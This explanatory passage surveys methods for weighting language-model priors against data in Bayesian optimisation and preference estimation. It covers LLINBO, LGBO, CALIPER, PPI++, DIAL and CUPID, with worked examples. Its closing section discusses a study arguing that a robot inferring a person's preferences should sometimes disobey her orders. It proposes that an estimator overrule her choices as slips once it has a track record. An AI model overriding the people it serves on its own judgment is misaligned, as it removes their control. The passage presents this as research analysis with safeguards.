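Chang and colleagues prove what they call a no-harm guarantee for all three methods. It concerns cumulative regret, the total amount by which the trials fall short of the best possible value. As the number of trials grows, the bound on cumulative regret grows about as fast as it does for ordinary Bayesian optimisation with the same acquisition rule, even if the language model gives the worst possible suggestions. This holds for LLINBO-Transient because each bad suggestion can add only a limited amount of regret, and the expected number of suggestions the method follows grows with the square root of the number of trials. It would follow about 67 suggestions in 10,000 trials, which is less than 1 per cent, and two or three in 20 trials, or about one in eight. The guarantee therefore rules out lasting harm but allows poor results in the early trials.

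In the experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo alone often stopped improving, while the combined methods took an early lead and beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation on almost every problem. GPT-5 mini alone did much better, roughly matching ordinary Bayesian optimisation, but LLINBO-Constrained still had the lowest regret on all three functions tested. Good starting points explain only part of the advantage, since LLINBO-Transient and LLINBO-Constrained also beat a method that took its starting points from GPT-5 mini and then stopped using it.

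A schedule cannot adjust when the model's suggestions get worse. In one tuning task, Chang and colleagues removed the background information from the prompt. LLINBO-Transient, which uses a schedule, then improved on its starting point by 4.0 per cent instead of 5.5 per cent, with a standard deviation between runs of about one percentage point. The two methods that check suggestions against the Gaussian process still improved by about 6 per cent.

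Even those two don't track how often the language model's suggestions succeed. They treat a suggestion the same way after ten bad ones as after ten good ones, apart from what the Gaussian process has learned about similar designs.

### Raising the estimates for a region

*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a method called LGBO, in which the language model names a promising region or point in every round and states its confidence from 0 to 1. LGBO then raises the Gaussian process's predictions in and around that region, without changing its uncertainty. The average prediction for the region rises by

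c × s

where c is the stated confidence and s is the standard deviation of the region's average value. Suppose the Gaussian process predicts an average of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A confidence of 0.8 raises the average to 0.68. Once trials have reduced the standard deviation to 0.02, the same confidence adds only 0.016.

The model's influence therefore fades only where there are data, which makes more sense than fading everywhere at the same rate. But that influence depends on the model's stated confidence, not on how its earlier regions turned out. A model that has been wrong five times can still get the full increase for a sixth, unexplored region.

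LGBO has a worst-case guarantee too. The usual bound on regret depends on B₀, which limits how far the true function can depart from the Gaussian process's initial assumption. If the model's region is misleading, B₀ becomes

B₀ + λ‖g‖

where g is the shape of the increase, ‖g‖ its size and λ its strength. For a region chosen before any trials, LGBO's scaling makes λ‖g‖ equal to the stated confidence, so the added term is at most 1. The proof covers only a single region fixed at the start, whereas LGBO asks for a new one every round. It also contains a slip, because it equates differences in the true function with differences in that function minus the increase. The argument works if the optimiser adds the increase back when it chooses a trial, as LGBO does in practice.

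LGBO's prompt instructs the model to "SIDE WITH BACKGROUND" when its background knowledge conflicts with the results so far, so only the Gaussian process can correct a mistaken prior. This worked well in a laboratory search for battery electrolytes, where LGBO passed 90 per cent of the best observed value by the sixth round and the other methods needed more than ten. On a chromatography task, the search slowed down when the researchers replaced the model's regions with random ones of the same size and confidence, so LGBO's advantage there came from the model's background knowledge.

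### Letting the data set the weight

In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) make the prior's weight depend on how well it agrees with the data. They study regression, which predicts a result, such as the price of a home, as a weighted sum of its features. A language model guesses the coefficients from the features' names, and a small data set, sometimes only 20 cases, corrects them. The weight on the guesses is

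γ / ‖m − m₀‖²

where m₀ is the model's set of guesses, m is the set of estimates that combines the guesses with the data, and γ is roughly the number of coefficients that the data can determine. If the estimates end up twice as far from the guesses, the weight falls to about a quarter. The estimates themselves depend on the weight, so the program recalculates both until they agree.

When Zou and Liu let the data determine the weight on the model's prior, the harm from wrong guesses fell by three quarters, measured against a standard prior centred on zero. They also tried a rule that either accepted or rejected the model's prior outright, but it accepted one harmful prior. A mixture that weighted each prior by how well it explained the data was safer, and never did more than 7.5 per cent worse than its reference in the external tests. Across 18 external problems, the language model's guesses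 helped on six and hurt on four.

### How CALIPER updates its trust in a prior

*CALIPER* (Chen, Ban and Fu, June 2026) applies the same principle to a search with several objectives. It chooses which molecules to test from a list of 100 or 150, aiming to maximise two properties, such as solubility and drug-likeness. Before the search, a language model scores every molecule on both properties from 0 to 1 three times, as a solubility expert, a drug-likeness expert and a generalist, and states its confidence each time. For the engineer, the properties might be speed and accuracy, and the roles might be a hardware specialist and a generalist.

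CALIPER combines the roles' scores into one prior for each property:

p(x) = Σ αₑ cₑ(x) μₑ(x) / Σ αₑ cₑ(x)

Here μₑ(x) is the score from role e, cₑ(x) is its stated confidence, αₑ is CALIPER's current trust in that role for that property, and the sums run over the roles. If the hardware specialist scores a design's speed at 0.5 and the generalist scores it at 0.8, with equal trust and equal confidence, the prior is 0.65.

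The engineer then trains the design, and its speed is 0.45. The residual, which is the result minus the prior, is −0.20. CALIPER fits its Gaussian process to the residuals instead of the results, then adds the prior back to make a prediction. The Gaussian process now predicts that similar designs will be slower than the prior alone would indicate. This corrects the prior locally while CALIPER continues to use it.

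The result also changes each role's reputation. CALIPER divides the role's error by s, a typical scale for that property, and calls the answer ε. The reward is

R = 0.5 − 0.5ε²

with a minimum of −2. An error equal to s earns nothing, a smaller one earns a reward, and a larger one incurs a penalty. If s is 0.2, the specialist's error of 0.05 earns 0.47, while the generalist's error of 0.35 costs 1.03. CALIPER multiplies each reward by 0.45 and, in some cases, by the stated confidence, then adds it to the role's account. Older rewards lose 1.5 per cent of their value at each step. If both accounts start at zero and confidence plays no part, trust in the two roles goes from 50 and 50 per cent to 77 and 23 after this one trial. CALIPER keeps a separate account for each property, so the generalist could still earn trust on accuracy.

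Shifting trust between roles does not help if all of them are wrong. CALIPER therefore reduces the whole prior when reputations are generally low. It also has a gate with three options for each property: using the prior without stated confidence, using it with stated confidence, or dropping it. For each option, CALIPER computes the residuals the past trials would have left and their probability under a standard Gaussian process. It then divides its weight among the options according to the average log-probability per trial, with a small handicap of 0.05 for dropping the prior.

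When there are few trials, CALIPER moves the weights towards using the prior without stated confidence. The share of weight that the evidence controls is

κ = √( n / (n + 4) )

which is 0.82 after 8 trials and 0.94 after 30. Chen and colleagues describe the default as conservative, but it is conservative only about the stated confidence. The prior itself gets the benefit of the doubt.

The gate also responds slowly to strong evidence. Suppose dropping the prior makes each of eight results 2.7 times as probable, and stated confidence makes no difference. Together, the eight results are then about 3,000 times as probable without the prior. Starting with equal odds on the three options, Bayes' rule would put more than 99.9 per cent of the weight on dropping the prior. CALIPER puts only 46 per cent there, mainly because it averages the evidence over the trials instead of adding it up, so more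 than half of the bad prior's influence remains.

### What CALIPER achieved

The main measure in these experiments is hypervolume, which describes how good a set of options is across several objectives. With two objectives, each option covers a rectangle from zero up to its two scores, and the hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, with overlaps counted once. The engineer's design A, with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for speed, covers 0.36. Design B, with 0.5 and 0.7, covers 0.35. They overlap by 0.20, so their combined hypervolume is 0.51. This number does not depend on which design she prefers.

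Chen and colleagues added either a fixed prior or CALIPER to a strong existing optimiser, using scores from the language model Qwen3.6-Flash. The table gives the average final hypervolume over five runs, with its standard error.

| Molecules | No prior | Fixed prior | CALIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL | 0.716 ± 0.012 | 0.726 ± 0.014 | 0.725 ± 0.015 |
| FreeSolv | 0.622 ± 0.000 | 0.574 ± 0.025 | 0.622 ± 0.000 |
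| Lipophilicity | 0.929 ± 0.006 | 0.928 ± 0.010 | 0.931 ± 0.007 |

On FreeSolv, where one objective is how readily a molecule dissolves in water, the fixed prior reduced hypervolume from 0.622 to 0.574 and CALIPER restored it. The optimiser without a prior had already reached the maximum possible hypervolume for that list of molecules, so the result shows that CALIPER can avoid harm but not that it can improve on using no prior. The differences on ESOL and Lipophilicity are within the margin of error.

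The researchers also ran CALIPER with a simpler acquisition rule. On FreeSolv, it averaged 0.580 over ten runs (standard deviation 0.068), compared with 0.480 (0.051) for a fixed prior and 0.503 (0.125) for no prior. CALIPER's advantage over the fixed prior is clear, but its advantage over no prior is less than two standard errors.

Chen and colleagues tested the reputation accounts without the full gate in synthetic tests, where they could control how good the prior scores were. When every role was misleading, reputation weighting scored 0.426, compared with 0.392 for a fixed prior and 0.436 for no prior. It avoided more than three-quarters of the loss caused by the fixed prior but still did worse than ignoring the roles. When every role was useful, reputation weighting scored 0.481, the fixed prior 0.479 and no prior 0.436. They give no margins of error for these tests, so the small differences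 may be due to chance.

A more sensitive gate is not clearly better. When the researchers made the gate eight times as sensitive to differences in evidence, hypervolume on ESOL fell from 0.756 to 0.742 with the simpler acquisition rule and barely changed in two synthetic tests. They conclude that a prior's fit to past results is not enough to show how best to explore.

### Errors that every expert shares

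Reputation accounts work best when the roles make different mistakes. On Lipophilicity, where one objective is for a molecule to dissolve moderately better in fat than in water, every language model tested made the same mistake of scoring this property too low. The average error was 0.23 for Qwen3.6-Flash, 0.30 for Qwen3.7-Max and 0.37 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the larger models did worse on this property.

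The researchers then added a role whose prompt stated which values counted as good. The average size of Qwen3.6-Flash's errors fell from 0.27 to 0.24. In a separate test with 24 trials, CALIPER's hypervolume rose from 0.940 to 0.946, about the same as the 0.945 it could have had with no prior. Chen and colleagues point out that a gate can reduce the influence of a biased prior but cannot supply information that the prior lacks.

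Zou and Liu found the same problem in regression. The errors in the coefficients had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrased prompts and models from two companies, Anthropic and Google. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. Treating the answers as independent only adds false certainty, as it does with a biased labeller. An engineer who asked five language models how fast a design would run might therefore mistake their agreement for independent evidence, when the models were mostly repeating the same errors.

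Stated confidence is not a reliable guide to these errors either. On ESOL, Qwen3.6-Flash's confidence rose with the size of its error. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, models predicted how well different prompts would work. Qwen3.7-Max, acting as a formatting expert, stated an average confidence of 0.93 and was wrong by 0.50 on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, acting as an expert on conciseness, stated 0.82 and was wrong by 0.10. Under LGBO's rule, the less accurate prediction would have more influence where uncertainty is equal.

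### Why early errors cost the most

A prior is most useful when there are few data, which is also when it is hardest to tell whether the prior is right. Zou and Liu give a formula that makes this conflict precise. Suppose we want to estimate one coefficient. Each observation has noise with standard deviation σ, the prior has standard deviation τ, and the prior's guess is wrong by δ. If δ² is greater than 2τ², the prior improves the estimate only while the number of observations is at most

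n = σ² / (δ² − 2τ²)

Let σ be 1 and τ be 0.1. If the guess is wrong by 0.5, the prior helps for the first four observations and does harm from the fifth. But an estimate from the data alone has a standard error of 1/√n, so it takes 16 observations before an error of 0.5 amounts to two standard errors. From the fifth observation until the 16th, the prior does harm that the data cannot reliably reveal. If the guess is wrong by only 0.2, the prior helps for 50 observations, and it takes about 100 for the error to amount to two standard errors.

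The delay matters little in a long search. If an optimiser needs four trials to detect a bad prior, it has used 4 per cent of a 100-trial search. CALIPER's searches on FreeSolv and Lipophilicity had only 16 trials each, and the first eight were random, so four trials would be half of the eight that the optimiser chose.

Early errors also affect what the optimiser can learn later, because CALIPER can correct a role's score for a molecule only by testing that molecule or similar ones. If a role scores a poor molecule too high, the search will probably test it, and the role will then get less weight. But the search may never test an excellent molecule that the role scores too low, in which case the error won't reduce the role's weight. The shared error on Lipophilicity was mostly of this second kind. Random initial trials help because they include molecules that a search guided by the prior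 would have skipped, but eight trials can't cover much of a list of 150.

Both kinds of weighting have this difficulty. A schedule requires someone to decide in advance how long to trust the model, with no evidence yet from this particular search. An evidence-based weight can keep a good prior for longer and drop a bad one sooner, but its first few adjustments rest on very little data. One compromise would be to start with a small weight and increase it as the model's predictions succeed. The search would then progress more slowly if the model was right from the start, but waste fewer early trials if the model was wrong.

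### What the corrections rely on

All these methods need measured values of the quantity they maximise. πBO and LLINBO-Transient gradually shift control to a Gaussian process fitted to those values. LLINBO-Justify, LLINBO-Constrained and LGBO combine the language model's suggestions with such a process at every step, and CALIPER compares each role's predictions with the measurements directly. CALIPER could therefore correct a language model that consistently overestimates the speed of the engineer's networks, but not one that overestimates how much she values accuracy.

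## How can the estimate be checked when only the person knows the answer?

No trial measures how much the engineer values speed, so LILO relies on a language model's interpretation of her words. Asking the same model to check that interpretation adds little, because the same assumptions will shape both readings. An independent check needs evidence the model hasn't interpreted, most obviously the engineer's choices between designs.

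### Why labels cannot reveal their own bias

With enough labels, it might seem possible to estimate the bias statistically and remove it. Researchers have tried this with language models that judge chatbot answers and tend to favour elaborate ones. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the labels alone cannot show how large such a bias is. In their model, the log-odds that a judge prefers a to b are

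θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

where θ is an option's true quality, x is a feature such as elaboration, c is the judge's bias towards that feature, and κ is its bias towards whichever option comes first. Now add δx to the quality of every option and subtract δ from c. The log-odds stay the same for every pair, so no set of labels can favour one version over the other.

The engineer has the same problem. An estimator with w = 0.5 labels designs as if she gave accuracy a weight of 0.5. The labels would be the same whether that is her true weight and the estimator is unbiased, or her true weight is 0.2 and the model's default has added 0.3.

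Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real labels. Changing the assumed bias did not change how well their model fitted the labels, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The size of the correction therefore comes from a prior assumption that quality is unrelated to the feature. Where that assumption is roughly true, the correction can work well. With five inexpensive judges, it raised the share of the best answers that the method found by 20 to 32 percentage points. But it made results worse on two benchmarks where better answers tended to be longer. The assumption is false for the engineer, who values accuracy, so the correction would remove some of her real preference along with the bias.

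Labels can still reveal effects of presentation. Showing each pair in both orders reveals κ, and showing the same content in terse and elaborate versions reveals c. Hiding the names of the outcomes, as suggested earlier, works the same way. But nobody can change a design's accuracy while keeping its value to the engineer fixed, so no such test can separate her preference for accuracy from the model's.

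Xu and colleagues propose applying a correction only if it improves agreement with a few trusted labels, which for the engineer would be her own choices. With at least ten trusted labels, this rule never accepted a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, although their data cannot rule out an error rate of up to 6 per cent.

### Combining a few choices with many labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human answers to correct an average of many model labels. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give this formula:

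estimate = ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄_n)

Here ȳ is the average of the person's n answers, f̄_n is the average of the model's labels for the same n cases, and f̄_N is the average of its labels for N other cases. The model's labels have no effect on the estimate when λ = 0 and are used at full strength when λ = 1.

Suppose we want to know how often the engineer would choose the more accurate design when the faster one is less accurate. The model labels 1,000 such pairs and picks the more accurate design in 70 per cent. The engineer judges 20 other pairs, drawn at random, and picks the more accurate design in six, or 30 per cent. The model picks it in 15 of those 20, or 75 per cent, including all six in which she did. Because the model favours accuracy slightly more often in her 20 pairs than in the 1,000, her pairs probably make accuracy look a little more attractive than usual. With λ = 1, the estimate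 is 30 + (70 − 75), or 25 per cent. A constant bias in the model cancels because it shifts both of the model's percentages equally.

The recommended λ is the covariance between the person's answers and the model's labels, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the labels. Here λ is 0.37, which gives an estimate of 28 per cent.

The gain in precision is small. With the ideal λ and a very large number of labels, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the answers and the labels. In this example ρ is 0.38, so the model's labels are worth about three more answers from the engineer. If ρ were 0.9, they would be worth about 85.

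Angelopoulos and colleagues' guarantee that their method always improves on human labels alone applies to large samples. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate what happens in small samples, where the program has to estimate λ from the same few answers. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 answers. A version that splits the answers into two halves to avoid bias needs a correlation of 0.35. The engineer's correlation of 0.38 is above both thresholds, but with 20 answers its standard error is about 0.2, so she can't be confident that the method helps. In an example with yes-or-no answers, Mani and colleagues find that no method is best across the whole plausible range with 20 answers, but PPI++ is best across that range with 50.

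An average also isn't enough to choose a design. The method extends to regression, so it could in principle estimate the weights the engineer gives to accuracy and speed. But it assumes that the pairs she judges are a random sample of all pairs, and LILO chooses pairs that focus on likely winners.

### How far to trust the model's ranking

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, estimate a score for every option. They combine comparisons of chatbots by 21 language models with comparisons by people, and minimise

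human loss + λ × model loss

where each loss measures how badly a set of scores explains the comparisons. With λ = 0, the method uses only the human comparisons. At the other extreme, where λ is infinite, it fits the models' comparisons first and then uses the human ones to adjust the result.

In the simplest version, that adjustment multiplies the models' consensus scores by a single number. Human comparisons can then widen or narrow the gaps between scores, or reverse the whole ranking, but they can't reorder individual options. If every model overrates accuracy, the person's choices can't correct the trade-off between accuracy and other qualities. A finite λ allows her choices to correct it, because they also change the consensus.

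Cai and colleagues show when relying on the models' ranking is better than using human comparisons alone. For a large number n of human comparisons, it has the lower expected loss if

n × Δ < (N − 1 − d)/2

where N is the number of options, d is the number of quantities the human comparisons adjust, and Δ is the extra loss per comparison that remains after the best adjustment. With 48 designs and one adjustable quantity, the right side is 23. If Δ is 0.05, the models' ranking is the better guide until there are about 460 human comparisons.

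That figure overstates how long the engineer should rely on a language model. The human-only method in the formula scores each option separately, so what it learns about one design doesn't improve its estimates for the others. A Gaussian process, or a weighted sum of the four outcomes, would use each choice to improve the estimates for all her designs, and would need far fewer choices.

DIAL chooses λ by estimating how well the other data predict each human comparison. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbots, it ranked 20 chatbots well with few human comparisons when it had all the models' judgements. The human-only method needed 800 comparisons to give finite scores in every run, since it can fail to do so when, for instance, a chatbot wins all its comparisons. With only 2,000 model judgements, DIAL kept improving as human comparisons accumulated if it adjusted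 λ, but barely improved if λ was infinite.

An adaptive weight on a utility estimator should behave this way. But Cai and colleagues estimate the pooled preferences of many people, and found subgroups that the shared ranking fitted badly. An engineer with unusual priorities is like a subgroup of one, and 20 choices would be very little evidence for setting λ.

### Correcting each quality separately

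An estimator might judge some qualities well and others badly. *NaiAD* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) allows for this when scoring 58,999 chatbot answers that contain advertisements. A language model rates each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance, coherence, effectiveness as an advertisement, and how likely a reader is to click. The researchers correct these ratings using human ratings of 684 answers. For relevance and coherence, they fit a smooth curve that maps the model's ratings to people's. For advertising effectiveness and likelihood of a click, they use decision trees, which allow sudden jumps, because a reader tends to be either persuaded or not.

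Such corrections pull ratings towards the middle, so the researchers then stretch them:

new rating = μ_H + (old rating − μ) × σ_H/σ

Here μ_H and σ_H are the mean and standard deviation of the human ratings, and μ and σ are those of the corrected ratings. Suppose both means are 3.5, and the standard deviations are 1.0 for the human ratings and 0.5 for the corrected ratings. A corrected rating of 4.0 then becomes 4.5.

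Stretching doesn't reverse the order of answers on any one quality, but it can change which answer is best overall, because doubling the spread of one rating doubles its influence in a utility function that adds up all four. The stretched ratings have the same mean and spread as people's, but this is weak evidence that individual ratings are right, because shuffling the stretched ratings among the answers wouldn't change their mean or spread. For the reader of LILO's news summaries, the better test would be whether the corrected ratings predict which of two summaries the reader chooses.

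### Making the choices the main evidence

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* avoids much of the problem by learning utilities from the user's choices and letting words only nudge the search. If an option fits the user's cue, CUPID adds a bonus to the score that decides which options to compare next:

bonus = max( min(λ, λ_max) × SD, λ_min )

SD is the standard deviation of the options' current scores, λ sets the strength of the cue, λ_max caps λ, and λ_min is the minimum bonus. Suppose SD is 0.10, λ is 0.8, λ_max is 0.5 and λ_min is 0.02. The bonus is then 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, so an option that fits the cue and scores 0.60 moves ahead of one at 0.63 but stays behind one at 0.70. A misread cue can therefore waste comparisons, but the user's choices still correct the estimated utilities. Because of the minimum bonus, the cue keeps some influence however many choices the user has made.

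In tests with four types of simulated user, CUPID found a suitable model in every run, with or without language cues. The cues reduced the average number of rounds from 4.2 to 2.2 for one type, 3.4 to 2.4 for another and 1.6 to 1.0 for a third, but made no difference for the fourth. When given misleading, repetitive and meaningless cues, CUPID chose models that scored about 79 out of 100 in mathematics, compared with 59 for a standard method of ranking models from pairwise votes.

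In a study with 51 people, who did not know which method had chosen which model, CUPID's choices cost less than the standard method's and received similar or better quality ratings. CUPID did best when people's goals were hard to put into words. The study had no version without language cues, so it doesn't show how much the cues contributed. The same basic arrangement could work for LILO, but the engineer would have to make more choices.

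### How many choices a check needs

The simplest check is to have the engineer compare some pairs herself and count how often the estimator agrees. Suppose she compares 20 pairs, and we flag the estimator if it agrees with her on 15 or fewer. The number of agreements follows a binomial distribution:

| True rate of agreement | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 70% | 76% |

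This test rarely flags a good estimator, but it misses nearly a quarter of estimators that agree with her only 70 per cent of the time. It also requires more than the 18 answers that LILO's main experiments collect in a whole run.

Some of the person's answers could both inform the estimator and test it. When LILO asks the engineer which of two designs she prefers, the language model could predict her choice before it reads her reply. Over several rounds, comparing these predictions with her replies would give the estimator a track record on utility, like the one CALIPER builds from measured results.

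*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's true and false positive rates separately on a small labelled sample, then accounts for both when testing the judge on a larger one. The engineer's 20 answers could likewise be used to estimate the rate of errors towards the default separately from the rate of other errors, but with so few answers in each group, both rates would be very uncertain.

### Choosing pairs that can expose the default

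Random pairs are a weak test for bias, because the engineer's weights and the default's agree on 656 of every 1,000 pairs in the earlier example. An estimator with w = 0.5 gets all of those right and half of the other 344, so it agrees with her on about 83 per cent of random pairs. The test with 20 random pairs would flag it only 25 per cent of the time, even if she made no mistakes.

A better test would use only pairs on which a judgement based on her feedback differs from the model's default, which is the label it gives before it sees any feedback. A program could make the feedback-based judgement by applying the weights she has stated, or by subtracting the model's prior as described earlier. If her feedback reflects her real weights, the estimator with w = 0.5 will agree with her on only half of these pairs, and the same test would flag it 99 per cent of the time.

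These pairs are informative because her answer must contradict one of the two judgements. If she chooses in line with her real weights 80 per cent of the time, each answer that supports the feedback-based judgement multiplies the odds in its favour by four, and five such answers multiply them by 1,024. When both judgements favour the same design, her answer barely changes the odds.

Many of these pairs are close, so her slips matter more on them. She picks B over A only 79 per cent of the time, so even an estimator with exactly her weights would disagree with some of her choices. If she were equally consistent on all 20 pairs, a threshold of 15 would wrongly flag that estimator 41 per cent of the time. A threshold of 12 would wrongly flag it only 4 per cent of the time, and would still flag the estimator with w = 0.5 about 87 per cent of the time. The 87 per cent would be lower if the pairs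 that the w = 0.5 estimator gets wrong are closer than the rest, as they tend to be.

The feedback-based judgement has to be separate from the estimator's final label. In the earlier example, the log-odds for A over B fell from 1.5 without feedback to 0.4 with it, so both labels favour A. Comparing those labels would not select this pair, even though the estimator is wrong about it. Subtracting the prior leaves −1.1, which favours B, so the pair is selected. This method would still fail if the model had misread her words altogether, so a few of the 20 pairs should be random. The targeted pairs also can't be used directly in prediction-powered inference, which assumes a random sample.

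### Asking instead of guessing

The engineer's time is limited, so an estimator has to decide which questions are worth asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate how much a question should improve the decision:

value of question = expected utility after the answer − expected utility now

Their system asks only if this value exceeds the cost of asking. Take the example in which nine in ten engineers care mostly about accuracy. An accuracy type values A at 0.80 and B at 0.54, and a speed type values them at 0.50 and 0.66. If one question would reveal which type this engineer is, its value depends on what the estimator already believes:

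| Chance she is an accuracy type | Best choice now | Expected utility now | After the answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (no feedback) | A | 0.770 | 0.786 | 0.016 |
| 0.53 (after one choice) | A | 0.659 | 0.734 | 0.075 |
| 0.12 (after two choices) | B | 0.646 | 0.677 | 0.031 |

If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.05, the estimator should ask after she first chooses the faster design, but not before that choice or after she chooses it a second time.

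With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this rule matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, on tasks including guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping. The researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task, for example by setting a fixed number of questions or a level of confidence at which to stop. The rule did less well when the penalty for each question was high. In one set of tests with Gemini, it scored 1.38 with a penalty of 0.10 per question, compared with 2.28 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0.

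The rule also brings back the circularity. In Dong and colleagues' system, the same language model estimates what the user wants, predicts the answers and updates its beliefs. An estimator that wrongly assigns a 98 per cent probability to the engineer being an accuracy type would calculate a value of only 0.003 for the question, so it would never ask it. The stronger the mistaken prior, the lower the value the estimator calculates for checking it. Some questions therefore have to be compulsory, whatever value the estimator gives them.

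Even with an accurate prior, this rule can neglect people with unusual preferences. Before any feedback, it gives the engineer design A without asking. A is best on average, but it is worth 0.16 less to her than B. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study this problem in *When to Ask a Question*, using a model with two groups of users whose preferences are mostly opposite. If one group makes up 90 per cent of users and there are only a few preferences to learn, asking nothing gives the highest average utility, and the minority regularly gets the wrong result.

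They also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Each question revealed whether a person ranked one kind among their top two, and lowered that person's utility by 0.3 times the amount one correct guess raised it. Four questions gave the highest average utility. As the researchers put more weight on the people who were served worst, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to ten. In their theoretical model, where each question lowers utility as much as a correct guess raises it, the best number can fall again when that weight becomes very large, because the questions leave people worse off.

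LILO's setting is closer to one where more questions are worth asking. It serves one decision maker over many rounds, and the average utility of other engineers doesn't help her. An early answer about a trade-off also affects every later trial, so it is more useful than it would be for a single choice between A and B.

### When the person's choices are mistaken

The engineer's choices are an imperfect standard, because people misread tables, get tired and change their minds. An estimator that always deferred to her latest choice would copy her mistakes.

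In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analyse this trade-off for a robot that takes orders from a person. The person knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order, though worse mistakes are less likely. They compare a robot that always follows the latest order with one that infers her preferences from all her orders so far and does whatever those preferences favour. They prove that if the second robot infers by Bayes' rule, with a correct model of the person, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one. Unless the person always gives the best order, it does strictly better, which requires it to disobey sometimes.

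The proof supports treating the engineer's choices as evidence, as Bayes' rule does in the earlier examples. But it assumes the robot has the right model of what she might want. In simulations where the robot's model left out features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, because the robot could learn to ignore them.

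The engineer might likewise care about something that isn't among the four outcomes, such as how warm the phone gets. Suppose she chooses a design that is slower, larger and less accurate than its rival and also takes longer to train. No sensible weights on the four outcomes can explain that choice, so an estimator limited to them would treat it as a slip. If she makes slips that large 7 per cent of the time, one such choice in 20 comparisons would be unremarkable, but the chance of making three in a row would be about 1 in 3,000. After three in a row, the estimator should ask her what it has missed.

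Milli and colleagues test a similar safeguard. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether its method of inference would have led it to obey if that order had been the only one. With the method they use, it should nearly always have obeyed, so a low rate suggests that the robot's model lacks something the person cares about. If the rate is low, the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were. For LILO, the equivalent would be to take her direct choices at face value in the early rounds, and to let the estimator overrule one as a slip only after it had predicted others well.

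More choices will correct random slips but not consistent mistakes, because the result that Xu and colleagues prove for language models applies to people too. If the engineer consistently overestimates how much accuracy she needs, no set of comparisons on paper can distinguish that mistake from a real preference. She might find out by using designs A and B on a phone for a day before choosing between them.
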